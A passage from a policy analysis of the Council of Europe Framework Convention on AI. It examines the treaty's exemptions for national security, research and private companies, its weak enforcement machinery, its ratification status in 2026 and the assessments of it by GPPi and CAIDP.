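Much of what governments do with AI has little to do with security or defence, such as checking benefit claims, choosing tax returns for audit, allocating school places and investigating ordinary crime. The whole Convention applies to these uses if they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and a state cannot exempt them by declaration. A state may, however, keep its security services outside the Convention and deal with most companies through voluntary measures, and national defence is excluded automatically. The signatories of the open letter feared that limits like these would leave a "hollowed-out Convention".

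### What a Party must still do

Most of the remaining duties are in Chapters II to VI of the Convention. Chapter II requires Parties to keep AI activities consistent with their human-rights obligations and to protect democratic institutions, the independence of judges and people's access to public debate. Chapter III adds seven principles, including human dignity, privacy and the reliability of AI systems. Chapter IV covers remedies, including records, complaints and notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system. Chapter V covers how risks are assessed and managed. Under Chapter VI, Parties must apply these provisions without discrimination and take account of the needs of children and people with disabilities.

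These duties vary a good deal in strength. A Party must provide an effective way to complain, but need only "seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with a machine, and "encourage" digital skills. It is only "called upon" to set up controlled environments for testing new systems.

José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, who examined the treaty for the European Parliament, described it as an "international baseline" below the level of EU law. In their *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), they noted that, unlike the AI Act, it does not explicitly require human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 8 provides for "oversight requirements" but does not require that a person be able to step in. Some of the treaty's weakness therefore comes from its general wording and would remain without Article 3's exemptions.

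General principles can still matter in court. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) is a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) that draws on seven anonymous interviews. It gives the example of a judge who, when applying national law, could rely on the Convention to stop an AI system from overriding human decisions in ways that undermine fundamental rights.

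The Convention binds states, so the table shows a Party's obligations for each kind of actor. Other human-rights law still applies to all of them.

| Actor | What the Party owes under the Convention | Independent oversight and state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Public authority | The whole Convention | Yes |
| Contractor acting for a public authority | The whole Convention | Yes |
| Private company, full application | Chapters II to VI, through national law or policy | Yes |
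| Private company, other measures | A general duty to address risks, possibly by voluntary means | Yes, but only on that general duty |
| Security service | Nothing for national-security activities, if the state uses the exemption | No |
| Armed forces | Nothing in matters of national defence | No |
| Research laboratory | Nothing before a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights; Parties still exchange information on risks | Only where the exemption does not apply |

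A Party that chooses other measures for companies must still provide independent oversight, submit reports and exchange information, because a private-sector declaration does not affect its duties under Chapter VII. These duties do little to constrain an individual company. The oversight body could criticise a government that had done nothing about AI hiring tools, but the Convention would not require the government to let the body inspect a particular employer's tool.

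### Research and testing

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". The exemption is automatic, but it does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Suppose a public university builds a system to predict which pupils will drop out of school. The exemption probably applies while the researchers check its predictions against old records. If three schools then try the system and teachers use its scores to decide who gets extra tuition, the trial could affect pupils' privacy and equal treatment, so the Convention would apply even though the system was still experimental.

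The duties that apply depend on who runs the trial. A public university would probably come under the whole Convention as a public authority. A company's own trial would come under the state's usual approach to private actors. If the state had chosen other measures, the government would owe only the general duty to address risks. The two limits can therefore combine, and people in a company's experiment may gain little from the exception for testing.

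The wording leaves other cases open. Training a system on personal records may itself intrude on privacy, but it is unclear whether training counts as an activity "similar" to testing. The treaty also does not define "made available for use", so a company that let only its own staff use an unreleased system might claim the exemption, although the system would already be in use.

Two provisions still apply to exempt research, the call for supervised test environments and Article 25(2). Article 25(2) requires Parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks, including those that arise in research, so governments may have to tell one another about dangerous research that the Convention does not require them to control.

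According to Hoxtell, the research exemption caused less conflict than the other two. Civil-society groups wanted obligations from the design stage onwards, because developers could otherwise build harmful systems without scrutiny. Governments feared that detailed rules would stifle innovation, and argued that the risks arise when people use a system. The final text partly addresses the groups' concern, since Article 16 requires Parties, where appropriate, to have systems tested before their first use. A developer that expects to release a system covered by this rule has to prepare for the test during development.

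### Enforcement without a court

If a tax authority used an AI system to choose people for fraud investigations and kept no proper record of how it worked, someone wrongly selected could complain to a domestic authority, and the national oversight body could look into the failure. Article 26 requires this body to be independent and to have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources", but the treaty does not specify whether those powers include fines, inspections or orders to stop using a system.

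The Convention has no court and no procedure for individual complaints, so if the domestic bodies did nothing, the taxpayer could not use it to take the government to an international court. In a Council of Europe member state, the taxpayer might still be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, but would have to show a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Another Party could raise the matter but could not force a ruling. Article 29 of the treaty, whose full text accompanies Rotenberg's introduction, provides for negotiation "or any other peaceful means of their choice". The Parties may also use the Conference of the Parties to reach a friendly settlement. The Conference has no fixed annual meeting. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

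How closely governments examine one another will depend largely on the first Parties. They must adopt the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and will decide what the national reports look like. In the GPPi policy brief *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, Hoxtell warned that the treaty lacks a clearly defined compliance mechanism, such as independent monitoring. Hoxtell urged the EU to press for published reports, a review of each Party's implementation and a formal role for civil society, but acknowledged that strict reporting could deter other states from joining.

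According to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*, the Council's Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies looks after the treaty until the Conference exists. The committee began work on 1 January 2026.

### Whether coverage can widen

Ævarsdóttir's committee had counted on reporting and peer pressure to bring more companies under the full Convention. The follow-up system suits that purpose fairly well. A government that chose other measures would have to describe in every report what it had done about private AI, and its readers would include the EU and probably Norway, which have chosen full application. But if many Parties chose other measures, the pressure for full application could weaken or even become pressure against it.

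Parties have much less information with which to press each other on national security, because they don't have to submit declarations or reports on it. If the Conference recommended, for example, that an ordinary police investigation should not count as a national-security activity merely because it concerns terrorism, governments that disagreed could ignore the recommendation.

Changing Article 3 would be harder still. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, and then every Party must accept it before it takes effect. A single government could therefore block the removal of an exemption. The Parties could avoid this veto with a supplementary treaty on, say, surveillance, but it would probably attract mainly the states that need it least.

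Courts might do more than the Conference. Hoxtell reports that the Convention could give national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, benchmarks for applying existing rights to AI. In the Council of Europe's member states, these benchmarks might influence cases about private companies, whatever the government had declared. In a national-security case, however, the government could argue that the drafters deliberately left such activities out of the Convention.

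The Council of Europe also promotes HUDERIA, a voluntary method it developed with the Alan Turing Institute for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Companies can use it, as can states that have not signed the treaty. According to Hoxtell, a training event in June 2025 involved 100 participants and 30 countries. HUDERIA could therefore spread the treaty's approach to risk beyond its legal scope.

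### Signatures, ratifications and the American position

None of the Convention's duties bind anyone yet, because the treaty is not in force. As of 23 October 2026, the Council of Europe had recorded 21 signatures and one ratification. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). The others are the EU, 14 more Council of Europe member states, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Some counts are higher because they treat the EU's signature as 27. Rotenberg, for example, counted 37 signatories in January 2025.

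Only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of Europe reported that the EU ratified the treaty in Chișinău on 15 May, during a session of the Committee of Ministers.

The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts only towards the total of five because it is not a member, so three of the four ratifications still missing must come from member states. EU countries are unlikely to provide them, since the European Commission planned for the EU to join on their behalf. That leaves mainly the 15 member states that have signed for themselves, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

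If the missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027. The Conference would then have until April 2028 to adopt its rules, and the first Parties would have until April 2029 to submit their reports. So evidence about how states use the exemptions is probably years away.

The United States signed on the first day, under the Biden administration, and remains a signatory but has not ratified. In early 2025, Rotenberg expected it to significantly influence whether other non-European states joined, as it had with the Cybercrime Convention, which then had 76 parties. By November that year, Hoxtell judged American ratification "highly unlikely" under the Trump administration, citing an interview with a government participant in the talks. The GPPi brief added that other states might follow the American example and stay out.

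Hoxtell's interviews also give an unusual account of who wanted which exemption. American negotiators, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, insisted from the start that they could accept binding rules only for the public sector and companies working for it. But the Americans reportedly wanted the treaty to cover national security, because governments with poor human-rights records would then be unable to join without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree, and the Americans eventually gave way.

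This account of the American position on security relies on two anonymous interviewees, one from a government and one from civil society, so it needs some caution. If it is right, the United States made the weaker rule on companies a condition of its participation, but not the national-security exemption. The United States has so far signed the convention without ratifying it.

### Criticising the exemptions and backing ratification

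Both of GPPi's assessments criticise the exemptions while supporting the treaty. In the November 2025 study, Hoxtell concluded that the treaty's limited coverage of private companies and national security left gaps in the most "rights-sensitive" uses of AI, but called the agreement "an impressive achievement" and urged the EU to ratify quickly. The study's summary overstates the exemptions when it refers to "exemptions of most private sector activities", because every Party must at least address the risks from companies. The GPPi brief, which first appeared in December 2025 and was posted by the institute in March 2026, repeated both the criticism and the call for swift ratification. Because of when they were written, neither assessment takes account of the EU's ratification.

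CAIDP had taken a similar position when the treaty opened for signature. In its *Council of Europe Unveils First Global AI Treaty, Garnering Initial Signatories* (2024), CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, said that the treaty "did not achieve all the outcomes we believe are necessary". Hickok still urged states to sign and ratify it as soon as possible, and CAIDP started a project to monitor their progress.

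Hickok made that statement, not Caunes. Hoxtell's study credits "Caunes 2024" with a sentence about most AI risks coming from the private sector, but its reference list contains no such work. The nearest entry is a 2023 LinkedIn article under the name "Caunes, Parrón", whose web address includes only the second name, so the sentence may not be Caunes's.

Hickok did not explain the group's reasoning in detail, but criticising the exemptions is compatible with backing ratification. The ministers settled the wording in May 2024, so refusing to ratify cannot bring back the broader drafts. Refusal only leaves a state's public authorities outside the treaty as well. Ratifying does not lower existing protection, because Articles 21 and 22 preserve other human-rights guarantees and allow Parties to go further. Joining also gives states that want wider coverage a say in the Conference.

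Supporting a weak treaty is still risky, because governments could cite their membership as proof that they had dealt with AI and use it to resist stronger rules. The unanimity requirement would also make the exemptions difficult to remove later. Critics who back ratification therefore have good reason to press for full coverage of companies at the same time, as the Parliamentary Assembly did. The 18 signatories that have not made a private-sector declaration must do so when they ratify, so campaigners will have a definite opportunity to demand full coverage. Governments can ratify without saying whether they intend to use the national-security exemption, so campaigners will have no similar opportunity to challenge it.
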